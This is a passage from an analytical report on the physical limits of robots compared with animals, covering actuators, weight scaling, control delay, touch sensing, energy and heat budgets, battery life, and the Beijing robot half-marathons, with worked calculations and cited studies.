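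The motor comparison also favors robots. The article defines power per kilogram as including gear weight, but its figure of 1,000 to 10,000 W/kg is for motors without gears. The supplement also lists some complete joint actuators.

| Actuator | Peak torque, N·m/kg | Power, W/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Bare motors (various models) | 14–25 | 667–10,000 |
| DLR robot joint, with 100:1 gears and a spring | 48 | 426 |
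| University of Texas actuator, with a screw drive and a spring | 72 | 94 |
| MIT powered ankle, with a screw drive and a spring | 164 | 329 |
| Muscle (various animals) | 6–133 | 50–350 |

With gears and springs, the motors deliver about as much power per kilogram as muscle. The MIT ankle has the highest torque of the three and the DLR joint has the highest power, so no single actuator has both. The insect-sized robot HAMR loses even more power per kilogram. Its actuators, crystals that bend when a voltage is applied, deliver over 300 W/kg on their own but only 38 W/kg in the robot. These losses show that integration reduces performance, but they also weaken the premise that robots have better parts, because a motor that needs gears is not yet a substitute for a muscle.

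Burden and colleagues argue that parts aren't the main problem by imagining a cyborg with the best parts of animals and machines, including carbon-fibre bones, animal muscles and a metabolism that burns fat. They suspect, but did not test, that it would not match an animal's agility or robustness even in a simulation where frames never break, motors supply any torque and the controller knows the exact state of everything. If they are right, this suggests that engineers don't know enough about how to choose a body and control it, because such a simulation removes most of the physical difficulty of fitting parts together.

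The study also covers only legs and is already somewhat dated. Since the Beijing half-marathon, the claim that robots run worse applies mainly to rough ground, sharp turns and unexpected obstacles.

Even if the argument by elimination is incomplete, it's possible to work out how parts get in one another's way.

### Weight that adds weight

Some of a robot's equipment weighs the same however large the robot is, such as its cameras, its computer and the tool it carries. Call this fixed weight F. The structure, motors and battery have to grow with the robot because they support, move and power everything, including one another. If they make up fractions s, m and b of the total weight M, then

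M = F + (s + m + b)M, so M = F / (1 − s − m − b).

Suppose the fixed equipment weighs 15 kg, and structure takes 30% of the total weight, motors 30% and the battery 10%. The fixed equipment is the remaining 30%, so the robot weighs 50 kg. If the designer raises the battery's share to 20% to make the robot run longer, only 20% remains for the same 15 kg, and the robot weighs 75 kg. The battery has tripled from 5 kg to 15 kg, but the robot runs only about twice as long because it has more weight to move. With a battery share of 30% the robot would weigh 150 kg, and with 40% no robot of any size would work because no share would be left for the fixed equipment.

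For the same reason, a better part can save more than its own reduction in weight. If lighter motors made up 20% of the total weight instead of 30%, the original 50 kg robot would weigh 37.5 kg. The motors would account for 7.5 kg of the saving, and the smaller structure and battery for the other 5 kg.

The calculation probably understates how quickly the robot grows, because the shares don't stay constant in practice. Structure usually takes up a larger share of a bigger machine, since weight grows faster than strength.

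The battery makes up 7% to 10% of the total weight of the four battery-powered quadrupeds in Burden's supplement. It makes up 23% of the weight of Ranger, which only has to walk. When engineers moved the power source of an early Atlas on board, the robot's weight rose from 152 to 182 kg, according to *Recent Advances in Bipedal Walking Robots*. Animals also have to carry their power supply. According to the supplement, fat makes up 18% of a 100 kg person's weight, and the gut and mitochondria, which turn food into usable energy, make up another 8%. That total of 26% is close to the 25% taken up by the engine, fuel and tank of BigDog, a petrol-powered robot.

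Extra weight also slows a body's response. *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals* estimated that the time an animal needs to overcome inertia grows with mass to the power 0.28 when it swings a leg and 0.35 when it recovers its posture. If robots followed the same rule, increasing their mass from 50 to 75 kg would make these movements take 12% and 15% longer, respectively.

### Acting on old information

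By the time a robot responds to a sensor reading, the reading is out of date. The robot keeps moving while the signal travels to the computer, the computer chooses a response, and the motor builds up force.

Balance shows how much this matters. Treat an upright robot as a weight on top of a light pole of length l. Once it is toppling, its lean grows in t seconds by a factor of about

e^(t√(g/l)),

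where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the pole is one metre long, the lean grows by 3% in 10 milliseconds, 27% in 76 milliseconds and 156% in 300 milliseconds. A late correction therefore has to be stronger, and if it is too strong the robot topples the other way.

A robot has even less time to react when its body touches something. When a leg lands, its load can rise from zero to several times the body's weight within a few milliseconds. If a hand's fingers close at 10 cm per second and the controller takes 50 milliseconds to respond to the first touch, the fingers move another 5 mm before it responds, which is enough to crush a strawberry.

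Recent legged robots react much faster than animals. *Hybrid leg compliance enables robots to operate with sensorimotor delays* (Shafiee Ashtiani, Aghamaleki Sarvestani and Badri-Spröwitz, 2021) puts the robots' delays at a few milliseconds. It estimates an animal's delay as 31 milliseconds times body mass in kilograms to the power 0.21, which gives about 76 milliseconds for a 70 kg mammal. If delay were the main difficulty, robots should already balance better than people.

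Animals seem to manage by relying less on fast reactions. Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*, simulated mammals of different sizes repositioning a leg after a trip. By their scaling rules, a 70 kg mammal needs about 485 milliseconds if it keeps correcting the movement from what it senses, but about 172 milliseconds if it plans the movement in advance. At a full sprint, the leg is in the air for only about 305 milliseconds. The muscles had strength to spare when the mammal relied on sensing, but the controller couldn't use it because strong corrections based on old information would have made the leg unstable.

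A spring can help because it pushes back without waiting for a signal. Shafiee Ashtiani and colleagues built a robot leg in which a physical spring could supply 70% of the knee's stiffness and the motor the remaining 30%. When dropped from 1.3 leg lengths, the leg coped with delays of up to 60 milliseconds, or with a controller that updated only 20 times a second. A motor that imitates a spring pushes slightly late, so part of its push adds to the movement it is meant to stop. For short delays, this unwanted part is proportional to the motor's share of the stiffness multiplied by the delay. Cutting the motor's share to 30% therefore lets the joint tolerate roughly three times the delay. The leg could move only vertically in these tests, so balance was not tested.

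Software can also make a robot more tolerant of delay. *Visual CPG-RL* (2022) compared several learned controllers for a four-legged robot. A controller that generates a walking rhythm and then adjusts it did almost as well with a 60-millisecond delay as with none, while controllers that set joint positions directly could not walk with a 90-millisecond delay. The effect of delay also depends on the ground. In *Learning-based Hierarchical Control* (2024), delays barely affected a robot's basic walking on flat ground, but the part of the controller that adapts the gait to terrain was more sensitive to them.

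### Touch sensors in a moving hand

Suppose a robot fingertip has 3,000 touch sensors, to match the 3,000 touch receptors in a human fingertip, and each sensor has its own wire 0.25 mm thick. Packed side by side, the wires form a bundle about 15 mm across, as thick as the finger. The wires from five fingers would form a bundle about 35 mm across at the wrist. In a human, 3,000 nerve fibres of a typical thickness of 10 micrometres would fit in a thread 0.6 mm across, before allowing for insulation.

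Engineers can save wires by arranging the sensors in a grid. With 55 rows and 55 columns, 110 wires can serve 3,025 points, but the electronics may then have to read the points one after another. At 10 microseconds per point, reading a single fingertip takes about 30 milliseconds, which adds to the delay before the hand can respond. Reading many points at once is faster but requires more electronics, which need space in or near the finger.

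Sending the readings to the computer is easier. If all five fingertips are read 1,000 times a second at 16 bits per point, they produce about 240 megabits a second. The fastest cable in Burden and colleagues' comparison carries 100 gigabits a second.

The wires also have to withstand repeated bending. A hand that closes once every ten seconds bends them 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift, or about 720,000 times in a year of 250 shifts. Thicker wires and protective sleeves may last longer, but they make the fingers bulkier and harder to bend.

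Motors in the hand take up space and produce heat. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces four times as much heat, even if nothing moves. Designers can put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as our muscles and tendons do, but cables stretch and rub, so the motor's torque becomes a less reliable measure of the force at the fingertip. Fluid-driven artificial muscles also take up space, and *Low-voltage electrohydraulic actuators for untethered robotics* explains that their supply lines make them hard to use in robots that carry their own power.

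### Fifty steps in a row

Clearing a table or assembling a cupboard might take fifty separate actions. If each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9% per action, the chance is 95%.

A robot can also improve its chances by noticing a failure and trying again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and d the chance that the robot detects a failure. With one retry, the chance of getting past a step is

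p + (1 − p)dp.

| Success per attempt | Failures detected and retried once | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 61% |
| 99% | Half | 78% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | 95% |
| 99% | All | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | None | 95% |

Detecting nine in ten failures and retrying those actions is about as useful as making every action ten times as reliable. More retries add very little, because nearly all the remaining failures are ones the robot didn't notice.

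A person who succeeds at each step on 97% of attempts, but notices 99% of failures and retries, completes a fifty-step task about 98% of the time. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time but never checks its work completes the same task 61% of the time.

The calculation assumes that a failed step changes nothing and that the next attempt is as likely to work as the first. But a dropped glass breaks, and a robot that misjudges a shiny handle will probably misjudge it again. Detecting a failure also depends on the hand. A robot that can't feel a shirt slipping from its fingers may keep making the folding motions after dropping it.

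Parts also wear out, and a robot with more joints has more parts that can fail. If each of 75 joints lasted 10,000 hours on average and failed at random, one of them would fail about every 133 hours. An animal can often keep going after losing some of its sensors, or even a limb, because others can take over.

### Strength against a gentle touch

A gearbox with a ratio of N multiplies a motor's torque by about N, but it multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning part, as measured at the joint, by N². At 100:1, that inertia is 10,000 times greater. If a robot finger with this gearbox bumps into a cup, it can't easily give way, because the motor would have to change speed 100 times as much as the finger does. Friction in the gears also hides small forces that might otherwise be detected at the motor.

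The MIT Cheetah uses a gear ratio of only 5.8:1, which multiplies the motor's inertia by about 34. The low ratio lets the legs yield when they hit the ground, but the robot needs larger motors to produce the same torque. Another solution is a spring between the gears and the joint. The spring gives way on impact, and the robot can measure the force from how far the spring bends. Burden and colleagues use this arrangement, called a *series elastic actuator*, as an example of useful emergent behaviour, because neither the spring nor the geared motor would do the job alone.

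However, the spring adds weight and makes precise positioning harder, because the joint can move while the motor stands still. One 100:1 drive in the supplement produces 101 N·m/kg without a spring, while the DLR joint, with the same ratio and a spring, produces 48. They are different products, so the spring may not account for the whole difference. But according to the supplement, the drive without a spring is unlikely to be capable of running.

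The same kind of conflict affects whole robots. In CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why*, co-author Kaushik Jayaram explains that improving a robot's forward speed may make it worse at turning. His penny-sized robot HAMR-Jr sprints forwards and backwards but moves less well sideways or over bumps.

### Tissue that does several jobs

Muscle avoids some of these conflicts because one tissue does several jobs, such as pulling on a bone and acting as a brake. According to *Mechanical control* (Reynaga and Azizi, 2026), most muscles produce at least three times as much force when stretched at a fifth of their top speed as when shortening at that speed. A muscle stretched by a sudden load therefore resists at once, before any nerve signal can reach it. Many muscles also change gear by themselves. Their fibres lie at an angle to the direction of pull and rotate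 more under light loads, which makes the whole muscle shorten faster. Under heavy loads the fibres rotate less, so more of their force reaches the bone.

A muscle and its tendon also act as a spring, and the muscle contains its own stretch sensors, called muscle spindles. *Skeletal muscle function underpins muscle spindle abundance* found that, in walking, muscles with many spindles work mainly as springs, while those with fewer typically work as brakes. When a running guinea fowl steps into an unexpected dip, it often recovers through the springiness and posture of its leg. Its muscle activity changes only after the first step, so most of the first correction comes from the body itself.

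A robot usually needs a separate motor, gearbox, spring, brake and sensor for these jobs, each with its own housing and fasteners. Combining parts could save weight. In the 75 kg robot, structure makes up 30% of the weight and the battery 20%. According to the weight equation, if the battery could also bear loads and so cut the structure's share to 20%, the robot would weigh 50 kg again but keep the longer running time.

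Researchers have built several devices of this kind. One is the worm-like robot in Kim, Ramaswami and Shepherd (2025), *Soft, Modular Power for Composing Robots with Embodied Energy*, whose battery makes up nearly its whole body. The robot stores 51.3 joules per gram, or about 14 watt-hours per kilogram. The 2018 version of the MIT Cheetah stores about the same amount per kilogram of robot, but its ordinary battery makes up only 7% of its weight. A battery that also has to serve as a soft body therefore stores far less energy per kilogram of battery than an ordinary one.

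*An Embodied Paper‐Based Microfluidic Al‐Air Battery for Enduring Untethered Insect‐Scale Robots* describes a more successful 2026 experiment with an insect-sized robot. Replacing the button cells in the robot's torso with a stiff battery that also carries loads raised its running time from about 130 to 240 minutes. Some of this gain presumably came from the new battery's chemistry, and the result may not apply to a robot that has to lift boxes.

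Other researchers have combined motors with sensors. *HASEL Artificial Muscles for a New Generation of Lifelike Robots* describes actuators that use voltage to squeeze fluid and can sense their own shape. Jayaram's robot CLARI combines functions at a larger scale by giving each leg its own motor, sensors and control circuit. Burden and colleagues recommend a similar approach, developing small groups of parts together and then building robots from them. This makes design more manageable, but the parts within each leg are still separate, unlike the functions of muscle.

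### Body or software

A rival explanation is that robots already have good enough bodies but lack the control software and the data to train it. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts because a company can copy better software to its existing robots, but it has to design, test and manufacture a better body.

Some evidence supports the software explanation. Better controller training reduced the energy a Unitree G1 uses to walk, with no change to its body, and *Visual CPG-RL* found that some controllers handled delay much better than others. Jayaram himself puts much of his hope in machine learning and simulation, according to ASME's *Why Animals Are Still Faster Than Robots*. Burden and colleagues' conclusion uses the phrase "construct and control", which covers both explanations, so their article isn't evidence for the body explanation over the software one.

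Body and control are also hard to separate because a good body can make control easier. The knee spring lets a leg land safely with a slow controller, and Burden takes the wasp with fewer than 400 neurons as a sign that robots could do much more with less computing power if they had the right bodies and engineers knew how to use them. Better software can also compensate for a poor body, for example by making the robot move more slowly or check each grasp with a camera.

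Researchers can test whether a robot's body is good enough for manual work by having a skilled person operate it. If she can fold shirts through the robot as fast and as neatly as with her own hands, the body is good enough for that job and the robot lacks only the software. If she can't, the fault could be in the robot's body or in the connection, since she may see the shirt late and be unable to feel it. To find out which, researchers could have her fold shirts with her own hands while wearing thick gloves and watching through the robot's cameras with the same delay. If she still does well, the problem is more likely the robot's hands and arms.

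Teleoperation is a poor test of running, because the operator's reactions are too slow. Researchers could instead do the cyborg experiment in simulation. If a controller made the ideal body as agile as an animal, that would refute Burden and colleagues' guess. Engineers could then add realistic weight, delay and heat one at a time to see which reduced its agility the most. A failure would be less informative, because someone might later find a better controller.

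A more general test would pair each of two bodies with each of two controllers and give every pair the same amount of training. Suppose the old body and old controller complete 40% of a set of household tasks, a better-integrated body alone raises this to 50%, and a better controller alone raises it to 70%. That would suggest that software matters more. But if the new body and new controller together reached 95%, the gain would be 55 points, while the separate gains add up to only 40. The other 15 points would come from combining the two, so they could not be credited to either one alone.

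## Energy: what a robot can carry and how long it lasts

An unplugged robot can do only as much work as its battery allows, however well its body and controller fit together. A person with 10 kg of body fat carries enough energy for about a month of ordinary life. A humanoid's battery usually lasts a few hours, and its motors sometimes overheat before the battery is empty.

### Energy per kilogram

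*Specific energy* is the energy stored per kilogram of battery, fuel or fat. The table's specific energies are round engineering figures, and its efficiencies come from *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*, the review by Riener and colleagues.

| Store | Stored, Wh/kg | Conversion | Work delivered, Wh/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lithium-ion cell | 250 | Electric motor, up to 96% | 240 |
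| Body fat | 9,000 | Muscle, 40% | 3,600 |
| Petrol | 12,000 | Engine, about 30% | 3,600 |

Fat stores 36 times as much energy per kilogram as the cell, and petrol 48 times as much. Muscles and engines waste a larger share of their energy than electric motors do, so fat and petrol each deliver about 15 times as much useful work per kilogram as the cell. Riener and colleagues put petrol's advantage over "a good battery" at about 20 times, which implies a battery of roughly 180 Wh/kg.

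That is closer to a complete battery pack than to a bare cell. A pack also needs a case, wiring and protection against fire. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes a humanoid's battery with two kinds of fuse inside each cell, connecting wires that also act as fuses, and a system that must stop flames from escaping if one cell fails. If such extras make up a quarter of the pack's weight, a pack made from 250 Wh/kg cells stores less than 190 Wh/kg.

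The motor efficiency in the table is also a best case. Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, measured the power a G1 humanoid used while moving its left arm and fitted a model to estimate where it went. In 46 test movements, heat in the motor windings accounted for 42% of the power and one kind of friction for 38%. Only 10% was mechanical work. That 10% isn't quite an efficiency, because the work recovered in lowering the arm offsets the work done in raising it. But it shows that a motor's best-case efficiency is a poor guide to how a robot uses power when it moves its arms.

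### A half-marathon on one charge

Suppose a 45 kg robot with a cost of transport of 0.5 runs a half-marathon, 21.1 km, in 50 minutes. These inputs are illustrative. The energy it needs is

0.5 × 45 × 9.81 × 21,100 ≈ 4.66 million joules, or about 1.3 kWh.

Storing about 1.3 kWh takes 5.2 kg of cells at 250 Wh/kg, or nearly 7 kg of complete battery pack. Using that energy over 50 minutes means an average power of about 1.5 kW. Most two-legged humanoids carry less than 1 kWh, so this robot would need a battery that is unusually large but not unreasonable.

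A 70 kg runner with a cost of transport of 0.4 would use more energy than the robot, about 1.6 kWh, because she is heavier. But 180 grams of fat contain that much. (In a fast race she would burn mostly carbohydrate, which weighs more per unit of energy.)

Published measurements suggest that a cost of transport of 0.5 is reasonable for walking. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* reports hardware tests in which a G1 walked forwards with a cost of transport between 0.44 and 0.58, depending on its controller. Those figures count only mechanical power at the joints, but the robot also needs power to run its computers and sensors and to hold itself up. Deniz and colleagues found that a G1 draws 135 W in total when it stands still.

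If c is the cost of transport for the movement alone and P₀ is the power a robot uses whether or not it moves, the cost for the whole robot is

c + P₀ / (m × g × v).

For a 35 kg G1 walking at 1 m/s, the second term is 0.39, so the total is between 0.83 and 0.97. This leaves out the extra heat that motors produce during walking, but it is close to the 1.00 measured for the humanoid X2-N. For the half-marathon robot, which runs at 7 m/s, the same 135 W adds only 0.04, so fixed power matters mainly at low speeds.

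The energy needed for running itself is less certain. In simulation, the figure for a G1 with an ordinary controller rose from 0.45 at 1 m/s to 0.58 at 2 m/s, but 7 m/s is far beyond that range. If the runner's true figure were 1.0, it would need more than 10 kg of battery cells.

### A working day

Most jobs involve more standing and handling than running. The next energy budget covers an eight-hour shift in which the same 45 kg robot walks 10.8 km. The standing power was measured on the G1, and a heavier robot may need more. The arm power is a guess based on measurements by Deniz and colleagues, in which moving one arm changed the tested robot's power use by between −5 and 27 W. The other inputs are also illustrative.

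| Use | Power | Hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, sensors and basic electronics | 135 W | 8 | 1.08 kWh |
| Walking at 1 m/s, cost of transport 0.5 | 221 W | 3 | 0.66 kWh |
| Extra computer for AI models | 60 W | 8 | 0.48 kWh |
| Cooling | 20 W | 8 | 0.16 kWh |
| Both arms | 30 W | 5 | 0.15 kWh |
| Total | 316 W on average | 8 | 2.53 kWh |

The robot needs about 10 kg of cells, or a 13.5 kg battery pack at 190 Wh/kg. The pack is 30% of the robot's weight, and at that share, adding more battery quickly makes the rest of the robot heavier too.

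A person needs 1.8 kWh for the shift, the energy in about 200 grams of fat. This assumes that she uses 300 W during the three hours of slow walking, the bottom of the range that Riener and colleagues give, and about 180 W the rest of the time. The person and the robot therefore use similar amounts of energy for the same day's work.

Useful work is a tiny part of either budget. Lifting a thousand 10 kg boxes by one metre takes only 27 Wh. Walking accounts for about a quarter of the robot's total, so a 16% more efficient gait would save 4% of its energy, while halving the standing power would save 21%. For a robot that works mostly with its hands, letting it lock its knees or switch off idle electronics may help more than improving how it walks.

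### Running times, claimed and measured

Current humanoids run for two to eight hours per charge, according to Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a consultancy report that draws on industry interviews. It gives a target of 16 hours for 2028. Most figures for individual robots come from the companies that sell them.

Riener and colleagues list a running time of three hours for light work or an hour and a half for heavy work for an earlier version of Digit. Boston Dynamics specifies four hours for the electric Atlas. Galbot, a robot maker, rates its S1 at eight hours and says the robot can work continuously by changing its own batteries, but TechRepublic's *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* notes that this claim lacks independent proof. Agility Robotics hopes its next Digit will work more than 20 hours a day, Ticong (2026) reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets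 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. That target covers a whole day with charging breaks, so it can't be compared with the other robots' hours per charge.

A running time also means little without the task. The same Digit can run for three hours of light work or ninety minutes of heavy work, and a company can choose which figure to advertise. A fair test would fix the load, walking speed, room temperature and time spent standing still. No such test of humanoids seems to be in regular use. *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a proposal from the US standards agency NIST, describes the DARPA Robotics Challenge as the last rigorous comparison of humanoids with one another. NIST designed tests for that challenge in 2013–2014. It now proposes to replace them with a set of movement and handling tasks that would show the minimum a humanoid should be able to do.

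The best independent endurance measurements are for a four-legged robot. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) walked Unitree's Go2 at 1 m/s until it stopped. With Unitree's own controller and no load, it lasted about two hours. With a 5 kg load and a controller the researchers trained without regard to heat, it lasted 19 minutes. In both cases the robot overheated with charge left in its battery.

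### Computers and the brain

A human brain uses roughly 20 W, about a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and can keep a runner in a lane while planning dinner. A robot's computer often uses more power and does less. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) added a third computer, a Jetson AGX Orin, to a G1 robot so that it could follow the lane markings on a running track. Versions of that board can draw up to 60 W.

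Over an eight-hour shift, a computer that draws 60 W needs nearly 2 kg of battery cells. One that draws 130 W, about the maximum for Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor, would need more than 4 kg. All of this power turns into heat inside the robot's body. Roland Berger lists both the conflict between computing and battery life and the difficulty of cooling a compact body among the main hardware problems.

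Engineers can reduce the energy a robot uses to run its models. Humanoid, a robot maker, recommends storing a model's numbers with less precision and switching the computer to a low-power mode when the robot has little to compute.

They can also move some of the computing to a server. Replacing the 60 W computer with a 10 W radio link would save the robot in the working-day budget 0.4 kWh, or 1.6 kg of cells. The server still uses electricity, but the robot doesn't have to carry the cells to power it, and the server can work for other robots when one is idle. Balance and grip have to stay on board, because the control loops that Roland Berger describes repeat every 5 to 10 milliseconds and a network delay could make the robot fall. A server can decide which shelf to clear next, because that decision can wait half a second. The robot would then depend on its connection, and a collapsed building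 or a field may not have one.

### Heat

The half-marathon robot turns nearly all of its 1.3 kWh into heat. If none of that heat escaped and the robot were solid aluminium, its temperature would rise by about 115°C. Runners cool themselves by sweating, and evaporating two litres of water would carry away all the heat from the robot's run. Most robots rely only on air and metal for cooling. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record had liquid-cooled leg motors, but Ségas and colleagues point out that liquid cooling adds weight, cost and power use.

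A motor that works steadily warms up until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. In the simplest model its final temperature is

T = T_air + R × P,

where P is the heat it produces in watts and R is how many degrees it warms for each watt. By Ségas and colleagues' estimate, an extra 10 W eventually heats a Go2 motor by about 20°C, so R is about 2. The robot shuts down at around 86°C. In a room at 26°C, then, each motor can produce about 30 W of heat indefinitely if its neighbours don't warm it as well.

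A motor can sustain less torque on a hot day. If its temperature limit is 86°C, it can warm by 66 degrees when the air is at 20°C, but by only 51 when the air is at 35°C. Because heat grows with the square of torque, the torque it can sustain falls by 12%.

A robot can use little energy overall and still have to stop, because one overheated motor is enough to stop it. Ségas and colleagues therefore trained a controller by calculating, from each stretch of walking, the temperature each of the 12 motors would eventually reach, and penalizing the highest ones. The controller would learn almost nothing from a penalty on current temperature, because motors take tens of minutes to warm up and a controller in training learns from only the last few seconds. An extra 10 W raises a motor's temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds.

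With the new controller, the robot walked with straighter legs, much as people do, which reduced the torque on its lower leg joints. Carrying the same 5 kg load, it lasted 174 minutes before the battery ran out. This is nine times as long as before on the same body, which supports the view that better software can make up for hardware limits. But the 19-minute baseline was the researchers' own, and Unitree's controller might have lasted longer with that load.

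An earlier experiment, described in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), used a controller that could sense the motors' temperatures and extended a loaded robot's run from about 7 minutes to more than 27. According to Ségas and colleagues, the controller's designers found that the robot tended to walk cautiously even when its motors were cool, which made it worse on slopes and stairs.

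Heat can stop a running humanoid much sooner. Inami and colleagues found that their G1's motors cut out after about 50 metres, and the robot fell. They trained it to use less torque, attached metal plates to spread the heat and programmed it to slow down when the motor electronics reached 120°C. At high speed, the electronics still reached that temperature in 22 seconds. With its speed capped at 4 m/s, the robot ran for more than seven and a half minutes, and the electronics peaked at 119°C.

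Arms overheat too. *FALCON* (2025) found that a humanoid struggled to carry more than 2 kg per arm for long because its motors overheated, especially at the wrists. In a simulation that didn't model heat, the robot carried over 3 kg per arm with the same controller. The real robot could still pull a heavy cart, since that took only short bursts of force.

Advertised strength can be misleading. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) notes that peak torque often describes a burst of less than half a second, while climbing stairs or lifting repeatedly takes minutes of effort. It proposes measuring the torque a joint can sustain over the work and rest periods of a real task. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) uses a heat model fitted to real failures. In that model, a robot's weaker joints eventually overheat under any steady load above a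 fifth of their maximum torque.

People can't hold a heavy load for long either, and some robots may already do better. *RAIPAL* (2026) compares how long each joint of a humanoid arm can hold a load before overheating with how long a person can hold it before tiring. The arm largely matched or exceeded human endurance at every joint. So although heat is a serious problem for many current humanoids, a better arm can overcome it, at least for holding things.

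### Remedies and what they cost

A robot that works 20 hours a day has at most four hours to charge. If it runs for four hours at a time at 316 W, it uses 1.3 kWh and has 48 minutes to recharge, which takes a 1.6 kW charger. Roland Berger warns that charging in 30 to 60 minutes shortens a battery's life. This robot would charge five times a day, so a battery that lasted 1,000 charges would need replacing after 200 days.

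Swapping batteries avoids the wait for a recharge, because one pack can charge slowly while the other powers the robot. The owner has to buy a second pack and a charging station, and the robot needs a reliable connector and usually a small reserve battery so that it doesn't collapse during the swap.

A power cable would replace most of the battery. At 48 volts, 316 W is less than 7 amps, which an ordinary flexible cable could carry. Away from a bench, though, the cable would soon catch on something or trip someone.

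Wheels save energy on flat floors, and a robot can have both wheels and legs. *X2-N* reports that its robot used 539 joules to change from wheels to feet and 210 to change back. Together, the two changes used about as much energy as six seconds of walking. If rolling used only 20% less power than walking, half a minute of rolling would save that much energy. The mechanism has to survive the changes, though, and loose screws, overheated joints and low batteries caused some failures during the tests.

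Springs could return some of the energy a robot loses with each step, as a person's Achilles tendon does. Riener and colleagues found that engineers had often hoped for this but had barely achieved it. The G1 simulations suggest an upper limit on what a spring could save in that gait. At 1 m/s with the ordinary controller, the motors' positive work contributed 0.33 to the cost of transport, and they absorbed work equivalent to 0.12. A perfect spring that stored all the absorbed work and returned it at the right moment could supply 37% of the positive work. That would save less than a tenth of the total energy in the working-day budget, because the robot spends most of the day standing.

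Better cells would help with everything the robot does. GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands* recommends cells with silicon or solid materials inside, which can also charge faster and last longer. At 400 Wh/kg, the 10 kg of cells in the working-day budget would last almost 13 hours instead of eight. To reach 16 hours at the same weight, the robot would need 500 Wh/kg cells or would have to halve its power use.

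The most ambitious remedy is *embodied energy*, building the energy store into the robot's structure. Aubin and colleagues surveyed the idea in 2022. A year later, Riener and colleagues noted that most demonstrations were tiny, tested an actuator by itself or used a robot built mainly to show off the method. If structure made up 30% of a 45 kg humanoid and stored about 14 Wh per kilogram, matching the newer worm-like robot, it would hold about 190 Wh, enough for 36 minutes of work. That would usefully supplement a battery but not replace it. The material would also have to be as strong as the aluminium it replaced, and damage to the frame would damage the energy supply.

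### Near a charger and far from one

These limits may not matter much in a factory. If robots work four hours and charge for 48 minutes, a company needs six robots to keep five posts staffed around the clock. The sixth robot adds cost, but the robots can work through weekends. Bain, a consultancy, assumes that humanoids will be active 24 hours a day, as fixed robots are. That is too generous, because fixed robots run on mains power, but a factory can come close with chargers and spare robots.

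Rescue, farming and construction are harder. The working-day robot needs 10 kg of charged cells for every shift, while a person can live for a day on about 600 grams of dry food, plus water. A nearby vehicle solves much of the problem, because it could carry a small generator that recharges the robot with a little over a litre of petrol, but this doesn't help a robot deep inside a collapsed building. Heavy work is difficult even with a vehicle. A robot that averaged 1 kW while digging or carrying bricks would use 8 kWh in a shift, which is 32 kg of cells. It would have to return for a fresh battery several times a day and shed more than three times as much heat as the working-day robot.

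The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers these jobs, but robots could meet it by taking turns charging, as long as the whole team cost less than human workers.

### A billion robots

The expensive part of powering a robot is carrying the energy, not buying the electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the robot in the working-day budget costs about 5 cents an hour to power, while Roland Berger projects a total operating cost of around $2 an hour for humanoids.

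A very large number of robots would still use a noticeable amount. If a billion robots averaged 300 W day and night, they would use

1,000,000,000 × 300 W × 8,760 hours ≈ 2,600 TWh a year.

The world now generates a little over 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, so this is between 8% and 9% of the total, not counting charging losses or the electricity that remote servers use. Power companies would have time to prepare. Roland Berger's optimistic forecast is for sales of 30 million humanoids a year in 2035 and 200 million in 2050. At that pace, there would be a billion robots in about 2047 if none wear out. The baseline forecast reaches a billion in the early 2050s. If each robot worked one eight-hour shift a day and was off the rest of the time, a billion robots would use about 920 TWh a year, or 3% of today's electricity.

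## Races and contests between robots and people

A contest tests how well a whole robot performs one task, since its motors, battery, cooling and software have to work together. The organisers set the rules before anyone knows the result. In running and table tennis, robots now beat some of the best people in the world. How much we can infer about other work from these wins depends on the rules and on what the designers left out of the robots' bodies.

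### The Beijing half-marathon

In April 2025, Beijing E-Town, a development zone on the edge of the city, held a half-marathon for two-legged robots alongside one for people. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). It averaged 2.2 m/s, slower than an average young adult jogs.

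The lenient rules let teams steer by remote control, change batteries and send in a substitute robot for a ten-minute penalty, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town*. Tiangong Ultra reportedly finished on its third battery. Vice's *Robots Competed Against Humans in the First Humanoid Half Marathon* reported that nearly every robot fell, and that handlers sprayed some with coolant and held others up on leashes. Only six of about 20 finished, and only four of them did so within the time limit, according to Engadget's *A bunch of robots ran a half-marathon alongside humans* (2025).

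On 19 April 2026, a robot called Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, won the second race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon a month earlier. Lightning's average speed was

21,097.5 m / 3,026 s ≈ 7.0 m/s,

compared with 6.1 m/s for Kiplimo and a top speed of 2.5 m/s for the Atlas of 2021. The fastest man in the human race on the same route, Zhao Haijie, took 1:07:47, as Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reported.

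### How the organisers ranked and helped the robots

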